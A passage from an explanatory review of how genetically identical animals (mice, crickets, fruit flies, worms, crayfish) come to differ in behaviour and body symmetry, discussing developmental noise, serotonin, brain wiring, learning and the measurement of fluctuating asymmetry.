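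From these records the researchers calculated each mouse's roaming entropy, a measure of how evenly it spread its time over the available places. If p is the fraction of its time that a mouse spends near a given antenna, and there are k antennas, then

roaming entropy = −(sum of p × log p over all antennas) ÷ log k

The value is 0 for a mouse that never leaves one antenna and 1 for a mouse that divides its time equally among all of them. With four antennas, a mouse that splits its time evenly between two scores 0.5. The measure depends on coverage, not distance, so a mouse that runs back and forth all night between the same two places scores low.

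The mice grew less alike in their roaming as they got older. Freund and colleagues also counted new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation where neurons continue to form in adult mice. Mice that had covered their territory more thoroughly over the whole period tended to have more new neurons.

This pattern points to individual experience as well as chance. The mice diverged over time, which suggests that something kept adding to their differences. If a chance event before birth had fixed each mouse's level of activity, the mice would have differed by a roughly constant amount from the beginning. All 40 mice had access to the same enclosure, but each mouse's movements determined which parts it encountered and which other mice it met. Earlier research had also shown that exercise and varied surroundings increase the formation of new neurons in mice.

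Chance still has a role in this explanation, because something must have made genetically identical mice start exploring differently. It could have been noise in the development of their brains, or a lost fight on the first evening. The enclosure experiment does not show which. Its correlation also does not show whether roaming more produced more neurons or mice that were already forming more neurons roamed more. Animals can also diverge without feedback from experience if an internal difference takes effect only as they mature.

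All the mice in the enclosure were inbred, which is the more important limitation when estimating how much variation remains without genetic differences. It is therefore impossible to tell from them how much more genetically varied mice would have diverged under the same conditions.

### A direct comparison in crickets

Sweep and colleagues made that comparison with the banded cricket, which reproduces sexually. They wanted to test what they call the standard model, in which only genes and environment produce lasting differences between animals, so genetically identical animals reared alike should show none.

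Five of the six cricket lines came from 23 generations of brother-sister mating that began in 2001, followed by about 50 generations of random mating within each line. Sweep and colleagues estimate the relatedness of crickets within each of these lines at 0.995 or higher, where 1 means genetically identical. The sixth line descended from crickets caught in Riverside, California, in 2014 and was kept in large numbers to preserve its genetic variety. All six lines lived in the same room at 27 °C, in large containers with unlimited food.

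For each test, a researcher placed a cricket under a small cup in an unfamiliar arena, waited 30 seconds and lifted the cup. A video system then tracked the cricket for 220 seconds, and the score was the distance it traveled. The analysis covers 238 crickets and 611 trials, with at most three trials per cricket, and adjusts for body mass and temperature. In the table, variances are in units of 10,000 square centimeters, and bracketed ranges are 95 percent intervals.

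| | Five inbred lines together | Outbred line |
|---|---|---|
| Crickets tested | 188 | 50 |
| Among-individual variance | 0.81 (0–1.6) | 2.3 (1.1–4.3) |
| Within-individual variance | 4.6 (3.8–5.6) | 3.4 (2.5–4.5) |
| Repeatability | 0.15 (0–0.27) | 0.41 (0.22–0.59) |

In terms of standard deviations, an outbred cricket's average typically lay about 150 centimeters from its group's average, and an inbred cricket's about 90. Sweep and colleagues calculate a probability of about 97 percent that the outbred line had the larger among-individual variance. The inbred crickets also varied more from one trial to the next, which lowers their repeatability further. Sweep and colleagues have no ready explanation for this extra variation, but it accounts for only a small part of the gap in repeatability. If the inbred crickets had been as steady as the outbred ones, their repeatability would have been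 about 0.19.

Sweep and colleagues conclude that the result largely supports the standard model. Genetic variation clearly matters in these crickets, since the variance among individuals was about three times as large in the outbred crickets as in the inbred ones. But an account that includes developmental noise also predicts more variance among the outbred crickets, because they would differ through both genes and noise, and the inbred ones through noise alone. The two accounts disagree about whether the inbred crickets' variance is zero or just smaller, and the pooled data do not settle this. The best estimate of the inbred variance is about a third of the outbred variance, but the interval for that ratio runs from zero to slightly more than one.

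The pooled estimate may also be too high. Average distance traveled differed between lines, but Sweep and colleagues don't mention a term for line when they describe the pooled model. If the model had no such term, it would have counted some of the differences between lines as differences between individuals. Their separate analysis of each line avoids this problem. In lines A, F and G, the among-individual variance was close to zero, as the standard model predicts. In lines E and H, it was about half that of the outbred crickets.

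### Whether clonal species are typical

The lines with near-zero repeatability are hard to reconcile with the idea that development always produces substantial behavioral individuality. Amazon mollies had seemed to support that idea, with repeatabilities of roughly 0.3 in comparable tests. Sweep and colleagues suggest that the fish may be the exception because they reproduce clonally, so their young lack the genetic variation that sexual reproduction provides. In an unpredictable environment, a clonal mother may leave more descendants if her young differ for some other reason, so that at least a few suit whatever conditions arise. Natural selection could therefore have favored mechanisms in clonal species that amplify chance differences.

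The suggestion is plausible, but the cricket experiment did not test it, and Sweep and colleagues acknowledge that it conflicts with reports of individuality among genetically identical animals in many other groups. For example, the mice in the shared enclosure belong to a species that reproduces sexually, yet they developed individual differences in behavior, as do inbred fruit flies.

The difference between crickets and mollies is also less clear than the averages suggest. The interval for the inbred crickets' repeatability extends up to 0.27, which is well inside the range of estimates for the fish. The crickets' trials were shorter than the mollies' five-minute tests, and shorter tests give noisier scores, which lower repeatability even if the animals differ just as much. Test length cannot explain the gap between inbred and outbred crickets, which took the same test, but it makes comparisons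 between the species unreliable.

Sweep and colleagues list several limitations of their study. They collected the data for other purposes and describe the analysis as exploratory. The inbred and outbred lines came from different founders, which may not have been equally varied. The outbred group was also much smaller than the combined inbred groups, although they argue that three tests of about 50 animals are enough to estimate a repeatability of 0.3 with good precision.

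Another possible weakness is the exclusion of 67 trials, about a tenth of the total, in which a cricket moved less than 5 centimeters and was therefore considered not to be exploring. If some crickets habitually stayed still, excluding those trials would have hidden part of the individuality the experiment was meant to measure. The effect could have been larger in some lines than in others, because the inbred lines mostly moved less than the outbred one.

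Lines E and H could have kept their variance for any of three reasons, and Sweep and colleagues could not decide among them. The explanation they consider simplest is that crickets from outside accidentally bred into these lines. The lines would then no longer be genetically uniform, and their individuality would come from ordinary genetic differences. Sequencing crickets from both lines would show whether this had happened.

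Small differences in the surroundings are a second possible explanation, because the researchers tested the lines one after another between June 2018 and May 2019. Line E was the only one tested in winter, when heating dries the air. But dry air cannot explain the individuality in line H, which they tested at the same time as line G, one of the lines with almost no individuality. Moreover, a condition that affects every cricket in a line equally would shift the line's average without making its members differ.

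The remaining possibility, which Sweep and colleagues find the most interesting biologically, is that the genes of lines E and H allow chance to have larger effects, as some genotypes do in fruit flies. If so, the standard model would hold for some genotypes of a species and fail for others. The estimates are too rough to establish this, since each inbred line had only 34 to 40 crickets and the intervals for E and H extend down to zero. Testing more crickets from all five lines in the same weeks, after checking their DNA, would show whether the difference between the lines is real.

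## Genetically identical flies and worms: tracing behavior to wiring and learning

Researchers tested at most 40 crickets from each inbred line, too few to show reliably that one line varies more than another. Measuring variation takes more animals than measuring an average, because the estimate depends heavily on rare individuals at the extremes. Fruit flies make larger samples possible because a laboratory can film hundreds of them at once. Geneticists also keep many inbred fly lines whose genomes they have sequenced. Researchers can silence chosen neurons in a living fly or examine how they connect, to look for the physical difference behind an individual's habits.

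### Measuring a fly's habits

Much of the evidence comes from a Y-shaped maze with three identical arms and no reward. A fly walks to the end of one arm, turns around and comes back to the center, where it must go left or right. A camera tracks many flies at once, each in its own maze. In *The structure of behavioral variation within a genotype*, the software counts a turn only when the fly has gone at least 60 percent of the way into the new arm, so a brief excursion is not counted.

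A fly makes hundreds of these choices an hour, and its turn bias is the share that are right turns. *Precise Quantification of Behavioral Individuality From 80 Million Decisions Across 183,000 Flies* (de Bivort, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) reports almost 80 million choices by 183,496 flies, recorded by one laboratory over eleven years.

If flies had no preference, each turn would be like a fair coin flip. By the formula used for the armadillos' X chromosomes, the standard deviation of a fly's share of right turns would then be 2.5 percentage points after 400 independent turns. The standard deviation between real flies was much larger, ranging from under 10 percentage points to over 20 across the genotypes that de Bivort and colleagues compared. Even at 10 points, coin-flipping would account for only 6.25 percent of the variance. If the distribution is bell-shaped, about a third of the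 flies in such a genotype favor one direction more than 60 percent of the time. A fair coin would be that lopsided in only about one of every 16,000 series of 400 flips.

The comparison with a coin assumes that each turn is independent of the last. A fly that turns in streaks will stray further from an even split than a coin does, even if it has no lasting preference, so a lasting bias has to reappear when the same fly returns to the maze. Buchanan, Kain and de Bivort (2015), in *Neuronal control of locomotor handedness in Drosophila*, found that it does, and that flies keep their bias for life, a span of several weeks. Every genotype they examined included left-turners and right-turners. A fly's turn bias in the maze also correlates with its preference for circling clockwise or counterclockwise in an open arena.

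Turn bias was unrelated to differences in leg length, the direction in which the gut twists, or how the fly folds its wings, which is evidence against an uneven body as the cause. Buchanan and colleagues also mated left-turners with each other, and the offspring were not left-turners. This result is evidence against mutations as the cause and for developmental noise.

Genes may still have a slight influence on the average. In the pooled data, flies turned right 49.6 percent of the time, and 47 of 569 genotypes had a statistically significant effect on average turn bias, while chance alone would produce about 28. De Bivort and colleagues considered whether right-handed experimenters could have caused the leftward tendency by how they handled the flies, but could not think of a convincing mechanism. The shift of 0.4 percentage points is tiny compared with the differences between individual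 flies.

### Genes that make a line more variable

Two genotypes can have the same average behavior but differ in how much individuals vary around it. Ayroles, Buchanan and colleagues (2015), in *Behavioral idiosyncrasy reveals genetic control of phenotypic variability*, looked for such differences in inbred lines descended from wild flies caught in Raleigh, North Carolina. A figure in Medical Xpress' *From gene to phene* (2015) shows the spread of turn bias within each of 159 lines. In the less variable lines, most flies turned left and right about equally often, while the more variable lines had many flies that strongly favored one direction. Some lines fell outside the range that covered 99.9 percent of outcomes in shuffled data, so chance in sampling the flies cannot explain all the differences.

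A fly therefore inherits how strongly it is likely to prefer one direction, but not whether that direction is left or right. Genetic studies that compare only averages would miss this inheritance.

Ayroles and colleagues then searched the lines' genomes for variants that were more common in variable lines. One candidate was *Ten-a*, a gene for a protein that helps growing nerve fibers find their targets. The search was only correlational, and lines that differ at *Ten-a* also differ at many other genes, so the researchers tested the gene directly by reducing its activity. This changed how much flies varied in their turning. Snyder-Mackler (2015) explains in *Behavioral individuality reveals genetic control of phenotypic variability* that reducing the gene's activity during one three-day window in development, when it normally surges, was enough to produce the change. This timing suggests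 that the gene influences variability by affecting how the brain forms.

The search also pointed to the central complex, a brain region that helps control walking. When Buchanan and colleagues silenced certain neurons that run in columns through this region, the flies' preferences became more extreme in both directions. The neurons apparently restrain a bias that arises elsewhere or earlier.

One way to silence neurons is to breed flies in which only those neurons carry a heat-sensitive protein, then warm the maze. In *The structure of behavioral variation within a genotype*, flies walked for an hour at 23 °C and, after an hour of gradual warming, for another hour at a temperature that switched the chosen neurons off or on. Each fly could be its own control, with the same upbringing and wiring before and after. Warmth alone could alter behavior, but de Bivort and colleagues found that flies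 without such proteins varied no more in turn bias at about 33 °C than at about 23 °C.

Genes can also affect how much other behaviors vary. Ordinary flies keep a fairly uniform daily rhythm of activity, but *Behavior Individuality* (Mollá-Albaladejo and Sánchez-Alcañiz, 2021) reports that flies with reduced activity of HSP90, a protein that helps other proteins fold, ranged from rhythmic to completely arrhythmic.

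These results make it more plausible that cricket lines E and H kept their individuality because of their genes, but they do not show that genes were the cause in those crickets. They also do not show whether a variable genotype produces more random events during development or dampens them less.

Lowering the activity of *Ten-a* or silencing neurons in the central complex changes how much turning preferences vary within a group of flies, so these interventions identify what regulates the amount of individuality. They don't explain why a particular fly turns left. That requires finding something in the fly's brain that differs from its sisters' brains and matches the direction or strength of its preference.

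### Serotonin in flies and worms

Startled flies usually run toward light, but Kain, Stokes and de Bivort (2012), in *Phototactic personality in fruit flies and its suppression by serotonin and white*, found that genetically identical flies differ in how often they do so. The *white* gene is named for the white eyes of flies in which it is broken. It helps neurons take in a raw material for serotonin, a signaling chemical in the brain.

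Flies with a broken *white* gene varied more in their response to light. These flies also see poorly, which might have explained the result on its own. But *Mutants of the white ABCG Transporter in Drosophila melanogaster Have Deficient Olfactory Learning and Cholesterol Homeostasis* recounts that feeding the mutants a chemical the body turns into serotonin restored normal behavior, and that a drug that blocks serotonin production made other flies behave like the mutants. Because the treatments worked in both directions, they are good evidence that serotonin can limit how much flies differ in this test.

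But serotonin does not affect every behavior the same way. De Bivort and colleagues gave similar drugs to flies from 157 inbred lines and tested them in the Y-maze. They also used their pooled records to compare flies with and without a working *white* gene, males with females, and warm tests with cool ones. The table shows how the spread between individuals changed, relative to the average.

| Treatment or comparison | Turn bias | Number of turns | Alternation between left and right |
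|---|---|---|---|
| Serotonin precursor in food | Small change | 16% and 25% higher in two experiments | Small change |
| Drug that blocks serotonin production | Small change | Small change | Small change |
| Broken *white* gene | Slightly lower | Mostly higher | Slightly lower |
| About 33 °C instead of 23 °C during the test | No change | 37% lower | 32% lower |
| Males compared with females | 6.8% lower | 7.5% higher | No clear difference |

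"Small" here means between a 10 percent decrease and a 7 percent increase. The drug and heat treatments are interventions, but the comparisons between *white* genotypes and between the sexes are correlational. Flies with a broken *white* gene may differ from the others in many other ways.

In Kain's experiments on light, more serotonin made flies more alike. In the maze, the serotonin precursor made them differ more in how much they walked but had little effect on how much they differed in direction. The effect on light preference may also be partly a change in the average. *Contrasting Effects of Larval Escitalopram and Serotonin-Synthesis Inhibitor on Adult Phototaxis* reports that flies with a broken *white* gene chose the light less often after eating either the serotonin precursor or an antidepressant that raises serotonin levels, and interprets this as a shift in the flies' usual choice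 rather than added randomness.

The effect of a drug can also depend on how the flies grew up. *Development under predation risk increases serotonin-signaling, variability of turning behavior and survival* describes male flies reared with spiders. The measured spread of their turn bias was 0.11, compared with 0.08 for flies reared without them. Blocking serotonin production lowered the spread to 0.10 in the flies reared with spiders but had no clear effect on the others. In the experiments on light, blocking serotonin had increased the differences between flies.

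If genes can set the amount of variability, natural selection can presumably favor more of it where the climate is unpredictable, as Sweep and colleagues suggested for clonal fish. Biologists call this strategy bet-hedging. *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster* compares flies from Kenya, where the climate is stable, with flies from Finland, where it fluctuates strongly. Although all the flies were raised and tested under identical conditions, the Finnish flies differed more from one another in their response to light. This fits the prediction, but the comparison is correlational, and greater genetic diversity among the Finnish flies could also explain the result.

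Researchers can check the fly findings in worms, which have a much simpler nervous system. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons in its usual, self-fertilizing form, compared with about 100,000 in the central brain of a fruit fly, and the number hardly varies from worm to worm. Self-fertilization also makes it easy to breed isogenic worms. Stern and colleagues (2017), as summarized by Mollá-Albaladejo and Sánchez-Alcañiz, followed such worms through development and measured how much each one roamed. Genetically identical siblings behaved differently even under the same conditions. Mutants that could not make serotonin, or that lacked certain receptors for it, showed different patterns of individual roaming.

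Using mutants allowed the experiment to test the effect of removing serotonin, but the mutants lack it from birth and in every cell, so the experiment can't isolate when or where serotonin acts. The results support a role for serotonin in individuality in worms as well as flies. They also show that animals can differ in behavior without having different numbers of neurons, so the differences must come from something finer, such as the strength of connections, gene activity or the worm's experiences.

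### Differences in the wiring of individual brains

*Family-based selection* cites a study in which 23 percent of genes differed in activity among flies with the same genome and nearly the same rearing conditions. With so many molecular differences, some are bound to correlate with a behavior by chance. An explanation is more convincing if it identifies a difference in a circuit that the behavior is known to depend on.

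In *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system*, Linneweber and colleagues (2020) traced differences in behavior between flies to the dorsal cluster neurons, which connect parts of the brain that process vision. On each side of the brain, some of these neurons send fibers into a region called the medulla, and in most flies the pattern differs slightly between the two sides. The size of this mismatch varies from fly to fly, and offspring do not inherit it.

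The researchers let flies walk freely in an arena with a visual object, measured how directly each fly headed toward it, and examined the fly's neurons. Flies with more asymmetric wiring in this circuit kept a straighter course, even though asymmetry usually suggests a defect.

The correlation between anatomy and behavior could have arisen in other ways. For example, habitual walking patterns might alter the wiring, or some earlier accident of development might affect both. To test whether the wiring influences behavior, Linneweber and colleagues manipulated the circuit. When they silenced the dorsal cluster neurons, the correlation disappeared, which suggests that it depends on signals from these cells. They also created asymmetry in the circuit, and the flies became better at heading toward objects. The second experiment is stronger evidence of cause because it altered the feature that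 differs naturally between flies.

Even so, asymmetry is only one influence on how a fly walks. A feature can predict behavior reliably across a group and still leave much of the difference between two flies unexplained. The experiments also examined only one behavior and one small group of cells, and a fly's turning in the Y-maze may depend on different parts of the brain.

The wiring differs between the two sides of one brain, which makes an environmental explanation less likely. Mollá-Albaladejo and Sánchez-Alcañiz mention that flies raised at 19 °C have more connections in the visual system than flies raised at 25 °C, so a slightly cooler spot in a vial might well affect a fly's wiring. But the two halves of a fly's brain share nearly the same surroundings, so a difference between them is more likely due to chance, such as a growing nerve fiber happening to branch toward one target rather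 than another.

Smell provides a similar case, but the predictor is neural activity instead of anatomy. The responses of certain clusters of connections in a fly's smell-processing region predict which odors that fly prefers, though this evidence is correlational. According to *Idiosyncratic neural coding and neuromodulation of olfactory individuality*, altering signaling chemicals or particular sets of neurons in the region changes how much flies differ in their preferences. These interventions show that the circuit regulates variation among flies, as the central complex does for turning. Showing that the measured activity causes a particular fly's preference would also require changing that activity and testing whether the preference changes to match.

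### What learning adds

A fly has nothing to learn in a plain Y-maze, so it must already have its preference when it enters. Experience could still add differences later, as it may have done among the mice in the shared enclosure. Manna and colleagues set out to measure this contribution in *Learning is a fundamental source of individuality* (September 2026).

Their apparatus consists of 64 Y-mazes on top of a computer screen, which colors one arm of each maze green and the other two blue. The flies explore for three minutes, then all begin a 20-minute task at the same time. Half the flies receive a mild shock from the floor of the green arm for as long as they stay there. The other half see the same colors but never receive a shock. The main experiment used 64 flies from each of 88 wild-type lines, meaning lines without a deliberately chosen mutation. Both groups came in equal numbers from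 the same vials, so they differ only in the shock and the opportunity to learn from it.

The flies made 497,450 choices. Those that received shocks spent an average of 23.3 percent of their time in the green arm, compared with 29.9 percent for the others. Mutants with poor memory showed no clear improvement even though they can feel the shock, which suggests that most of the change in ordinary flies came from learning.

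Individual performance varied more among the flies that received shocks. Its distribution within a line was also often lopsided or otherwise irregular in these flies, whereas without shocks it usually followed a bell curve. Variance alone would not capture this change in shape, because a line divided into good and bad performers can have the same variance as one that follows a bell curve.

Manna and colleagues therefore measured the shape of each distribution separately from its width. They divided the range between the best and worst fly in a group into ten equal intervals and counted the flies in each. From these counts they calculated an entropy, which they call residual individuality. It works like the roaming entropy of the mice, with intervals in place of antennas, and uses the same scale from 0 to 1. It is 1 if the flies are spread equally across all ten intervals and about 0.3 if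 half are in the lowest interval and half in the highest. Doubling every difference between flies does not change the entropy, because the intervals become twice as wide. Manna and colleagues reason that noise from before the task should affect the average and width of a distribution, so a change in its shape must have come from the task.

The divergence between two shapes measures how much they differ and is 0 when they are identical. The average divergence between lines was 0.70 without shocks and 0.83 with them, so learning made the lines differ more in how their members varied from one another.

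The measure is easily distorted in groups this small. After Manna and colleagues excluded flies that seemed injured, each line had about 30 flies per treatment, or about three per interval. A single very poor performer could widen the range and leave the rest in fewer intervals. Groups from two vials of the same line, with at most 16 flies each, had an average divergence of about 2, far more than the divergence between different lines. The smaller groups probably explain much of that, but sampling error can clearly produce a difference in shape with ease. However, the divergence between vials was no greater with shocks than without, so sampling error does not readily explain why shocks increased the divergence between lines.

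Part of the effect seems to come from where each fly happened to start. A fly in the green arm received a shock at once, while a fly in a blue arm received none until its first wrong choice. The influence of the starting arm soon faded in flies that never received shocks, but in those that did, it was still visible after 50 choices, especially in flies that initially preferred green but eventually learned to avoid it. Manna and colleagues compare this to the butterfly effect, in which a tiny initial difference grows until it changes the outcome.

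This part of the evidence is correlational, because nobody assigned the flies to their starting arms. Flies that liked green were more likely to be in the green arm when the task began, so the starting arm partly reflected an existing preference. The researchers grouped flies by initial preference to reduce this problem, but a stronger test would start the task for each fly when it entered a randomly chosen arm.

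Manna and colleagues also simulated flies that decided how long to stay in an arm and which way to turn on leaving it. If a simulated fly could learn, it adjusted these tendencies after each shock. The researchers removed one component at a time to see which ones they needed to reproduce the behavior of real flies. The table lists the four versions from best fit to worst.

| Version | Do lines differ? | Do flies of one line differ at the start? | Can flies learn? |
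|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No learning | Yes | Yes | No |
| No genetics | No | Yes | Yes |
| No individuality | Yes | No | Yes |

The worst version is the most informative about developmental noise. Its flies could learn, and chance affected their choices, but each fly began with the same tendencies as the rest of its line. These flies differed from one another less than real flies do, most obviously in the number of choices they made. Learning during the task therefore cannot explain most of the individuality. Differences that existed before the task, whether from developmental noise or earlier experience, mattered much more.

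The version without learning did nearly as well as the full model, and for some lines learning seemed not to matter. But it could not reproduce how behavior changed during the task or the large number of irregular distributions. Those distributions do not appear to result simply from shocked flies making fewer choices (about 63 on average, compared with 89), which makes each fly's score noisier. The version without learning included the immediate effect of shocks on activity and still did not produce the irregular distributions.

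Differences in sensitivity to the shock are harder to rule out. A fly's change in speed when the shocks began did not correlate with its performance, but Manna and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed a more complicated relation. Experimenters often control for sensitivity by giving a second animal the same shocks at the same moments, whatever it does, so that it has nothing to learn from them. Manna and colleagues decided against this control because no two flies are similar enough to make a fair pair. Randomly paired flies would not be matched individually, but testing thousands of them could still show whether uncontrollable shocks alone change the shape of the distribution.

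The study's title calls learning a fundamental source of individuality, a stronger claim than a 20-minute task can support. Flies that diverge during one session might converge again once they have all learned to avoid green. Manna and colleagues tested one wild-type line on four days out of five and found that individual performance changed over time. But they also switched the shocked color from day to day, and halfway through they changed whether the shock stayed in one arm or followed a color around the maze. Repeating the same task with many lines would show more clearly how much of the divergence lasts.

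## Differences between the left and right sides of one body

The visual wiring that Linneweber and colleagues examined in flies differed between the two sides of each brain. Biologists have used left-right differences to study developmental noise since the early 1950s, and the method doesn't require clones or inbred lines. An animal's two sides share a genome and nearly the same surroundings, so a difference between its left and right legs is probably due to chance, provided that neither side is regularly longer.

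Each leg's length is the sum of a part that both legs share, due to genes, food and age, and a random deviation of its own. Subtracting left from right removes the shared part:

right − left = right deviation − left deviation

If the two deviations are independent and equally variable, the variance of the right-minus-left difference is twice the variance of either one. Half of that variance therefore estimates how much chance adds to the variance of a single leg.

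The subtraction also removes any noise the two sides share. If a chance event in the early embryo makes an animal grow large all over, both its legs will be long, and the difference between them will not reflect that event. Vogt and colleagues add that nerves and circulation link the two sides of a crayfish, which may allow the body to correct an imbalance. For both reasons, left-right differences tend to understate the total effect of developmental noise.

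### Three patterns of asymmetry

Large body parts usually differ by more millimeters than small ones, so biologists often divide the difference by the size of the part:

asymmetry of one animal = (right − left) ÷ average of right and left

An animal with a right leg of 20.2 millimeters and a left leg of 19.8 has an asymmetry score of 2 percent, which is the 0.4-millimeter difference divided by the average length of 20. Fluctuating asymmetry is the spread of these scores across a group of animals when the scores form a bell curve around zero. Researchers express it as the variance of the scores or as their average with plus and minus signs ignored.

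The differences are usually tiny. A. Richard Palmer's *Waltzing with Asymmetry* (1996) collects published averages ranging from 0.1 percent for earwig forceps to 5.8 percent for the number of cells in a lacewing's forewing. The average for the wing feathers of various birds was 0.9 percent. These figures are too high because they include measurement error.

Two other patterns can look similar in a small sample. In directional asymmetry, one particular side is larger on average. Human arm bones, for example, tend to be longer on the right. In antisymmetry, each animal has one larger side, but the side varies from animal to animal. A lobster has one heavy crusher claw, which is on the right in about half of all lobsters. On a graph of right minus left, directional asymmetry moves the center of the curve away from zero, while antisymmetry flattens the curve or splits it into two humps.

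Only fluctuating asymmetry is good evidence of noise. Stige, David and Alibert (2006) attribute its ideal form to imprecise development, because no genetic or environmental difference between the sides explains it. Palmer (1997) points out in *Three Forms of Subtle Bilateral Variation* that the other two patterns suggest something repeatable is acting on the sides, though they do not prove it.

Confusing the patterns can lead to the wrong conclusion about a gene. Sheep blowflies evolved resistance to the pesticide Diazinon within 12 years of its introduction, and at first the resistant flies had more uneven bristles than other flies. The resistance gene seemed to have made development less precise. But according to Palmer, the flies showed weak to modest antisymmetry, so the gene may have influenced asymmetry directly. Other biologists dispute this interpretation because antisymmetry can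 arise without a gene for it in some mathematical models of development. Most studies could not distinguish between the patterns. Palmer calculates that even a seemingly obvious case of antisymmetry differs significantly from a bell curve only in samples of at least 60 animals.

### Measurement error that looks like asymmetry

Measurement error is random and affects each side independently, so it produces left-right differences with the same bell curve around zero as fluctuating asymmetry. If a biologist measured every leg of five animals twice, with errors of up to 0.2 millimeters, an animal's left and right measurements could differ by up to 0.4 millimeters even if its two legs were exactly equal in length.

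| Animal | Left, first time | Right, first time | Difference | Left, second time | Right, second time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19.9 | 20.2 | +0.3 | 20.1 | 19.9 | −0.2 |
| B | 21.1 | 20.9 | −0.2 | 21.0 | 21.1 | +0.1 |
| C | 19.0 | 19.1 | +0.1 | 18.8 | 19.1 | +0.3 |
| D | 20.7 | 20.4 | −0.3 | 20.5 | 20.6 | +0.1 |
| E | 19.4 | 19.5 | +0.1 | 19.7 | 19.4 | −0.3 |

In the first round of measurements, the signed differences between left and right legs average zero, and the absolute differences average 0.2 millimeters, or 1 percent of leg length. That is a typical value for fluctuating asymmetry, although none of these animals is asymmetrical. The second round gives the same average absolute difference, but in four of the five animals the other leg now measures longer.

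The standard remedy, which Palmer developed with his colleague Strobeck, is to measure both sides at least twice and compare two quantities. The interaction mean square reflects how much the left-right difference varies from animal to animal. The error mean square reflects how much repeated measurements of the same leg vary. With two rounds of measurement, the formulas are:

interaction mean square = sum of (animal's average difference − group's average difference)² ÷ (number of animals − 1)

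error mean square = sum of (first measurement − second measurement)² ÷ (2 × number of legs)

In the example, the animals' average differences are 0.05, −0.05, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, which average zero across the group. Their squares add up to 0.065, and dividing by 4 gives an interaction mean square of about 0.016. The squared differences between repeated measurements add up to 0.40, and dividing by 20 gives an error mean square of 0.020. If there is no real asymmetry, the two mean squares should be about equal, and here their ratio is 0.8. With only five animals, the ratio would have to exceed about 3.5 to be statistically significant. When asymmetry is real, subtracting the error mean square from the interaction mean square and dividing by the number of rounds gives the variance that noise adds to one leg.

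Measurements can be reliable for leg length but unreliable for the difference between left and right legs. In the example, leg length has a repeatability of about 0.97 because the animals differ in size by far more than the biologist's errors, but the left-right difference is so small that the same errors obscure it. Palmer cites a study of ten human body measurements in which repeatability was 90 to 99 percent for the measurements but only 24 to 43 percent for the differences between sides.

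Dividing the error by the size of the part can also mislead. An error of 1 millimeter is 10 percent of a 10-millimeter part but only 1 percent of a 100-millimeter part, so large animals will seem more symmetrical than small ones even when their errors are the same size. A biologist who expects asymmetrical animals to die young could mistake this for evidence that only the symmetrical ones survived to full size.

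Palmer (1994, *Fluctuating asymmetry analyses*) calls failing to test for measurement error perhaps the most common and important oversight in the field. Repeated measurement has since become common practice, according to Van Dongen (2015, *Variation in Measurement Error in Asymmetry Studies*).

### Left and right in marbled crayfish

Vogt and colleagues looked for fluctuating asymmetry in the clonal crayfish whose sense organs they had counted, comparing the numbers of smell hairs and taste bristles on the left and right sides of 168 juveniles from four mothers. The average asymmetry was −0.34 percent for the smell hairs and −0.32 percent for the taste bristles, so neither side regularly had more. Across stages and broods, asymmetry mostly stayed between −3 and +3 percent, with extremes of about 6 percent in either direction.

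Those percentages are hard to compare with figures for other species because of how the paper prints its formula:

100 × (R − L)/(R + L) × ½

Evaluated from left to right, the formula gives a quarter of the usual index. A crayfish with 10 hairs on the left and 12 on the right would score about 4.5 percent instead of the usual 18.2 percent. Vogt and colleagues probably meant the ½ to apply to R + L, which would give the usual index, but this is not clear from the paper. The uncertainty does not affect comparisons between the crayfish.

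Vogt and colleagues infer from the averages near zero that their crayfish were healthy, but those averages only rule out directional asymmetry. Studies that link asymmetry to poor health rely on its spread, which could be wide in a sickly population even if the average were zero. The researchers also do not report counting the same hairs twice. Counting under a microscope may be more reliable than measuring with a ruler, but one miscounted hair matters when the sides differ by only one or two.

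Vogt and colleagues used shed shells to follow asymmetry in individual crayfish through as many as eight molts. In one animal, the side with more smell hairs switched twice between the 6th and 14th stages, and so did the side with more taste bristles on the second pair of legs. They infer that the body corrects an asymmetry once it exceeds a certain size.

Chance could produce the same reversals without any correction, because each molt adds new hairs and bristles in irregular numbers. The same animal gained 5 smell hairs and 16 taste bristles at one stage, then 11 and 60 at the next, although its shell grew by almost the same amount both times. To demonstrate correction, researchers would have to show in many animals that large asymmetries shrink more than they would from random additions alone. Either way, these asymmetries are temporary, unlike the marbled color patterns, which remained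 recognizable from molt to molt.

### Asymmetry as a sign of stress, health and mate quality

Developmental stability is the body's ability to counteract random disturbances. If stress weakens this ability, stressed animals should be more asymmetrical, and measuring their asymmetry could reveal that a population is in trouble before its members begin to die. *Lizards from Urban Areas Are More Asymmetric* argues that such a test would be useful because conservation biologists need an early indicator that is cheap and does not harm the animals.

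Palmer's 1996 review lists early studies that linked greater asymmetry to extreme temperatures, food shortages, pollution, parasites and inbreeding. Experiments with laboratory flies also suggested that asymmetry rises before mortality does. In sand lizards, the scales on the two sides matched best at an intermediate temperature.

If having two matching copies of most genes makes development less precise, inbred guinea pigs, mice and crickets will show more noise than ordinary populations. This affects how far experiments on them can be trusted. Many studies have found that animals with more genes whose two copies differ are more symmetrical, but others have not. Palmer suggests that the effect may depend on stress. In mosquitofish raised at 25 °C, asymmetry was unrelated to the number of such genes, but at 32 °C fish with more of them were more symmetrical. If that holds for other species,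 comfortable laboratory conditions should limit the extra noise in inbred animals.

Asymmetry became much better known when researchers linked it to mate choice. Anders Pape Møller reported that female barn swallows preferred males with symmetrical tail feathers, and that asymmetrical males were less likely to survive to the following year. Symmetry might help females find healthy mates. Birds respond to some feather and color asymmetries when experimenters make them conspicuous, but Palmer doubts that animals can notice the natural left-right differences in most traits, which are often 1 percent or less. Females may instead prefer some more visible quality that symmetrical males have.

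Research on human faces followed a similar course. *Perceived attractiveness of Czech faces across 10 cultures* cites studies that associate facial asymmetry with illness, lower intelligence and lower attractiveness. It also cites studies that found no connection with attractiveness, and criticism that unsuitable statistics had often exaggerated the effects.

Tests of variability need large samples. Palmer calculates that a study with 40 animals in each group has only a 75 percent chance of detecting a twofold difference in variance, and that few studies use more animals than that. If the true effect is modest, a small study will reach statistical significance mainly when chance has inflated the result. Because journals rarely publish negative results, the published studies are likely to overstate the effect, and pooling them will not remove the bias.

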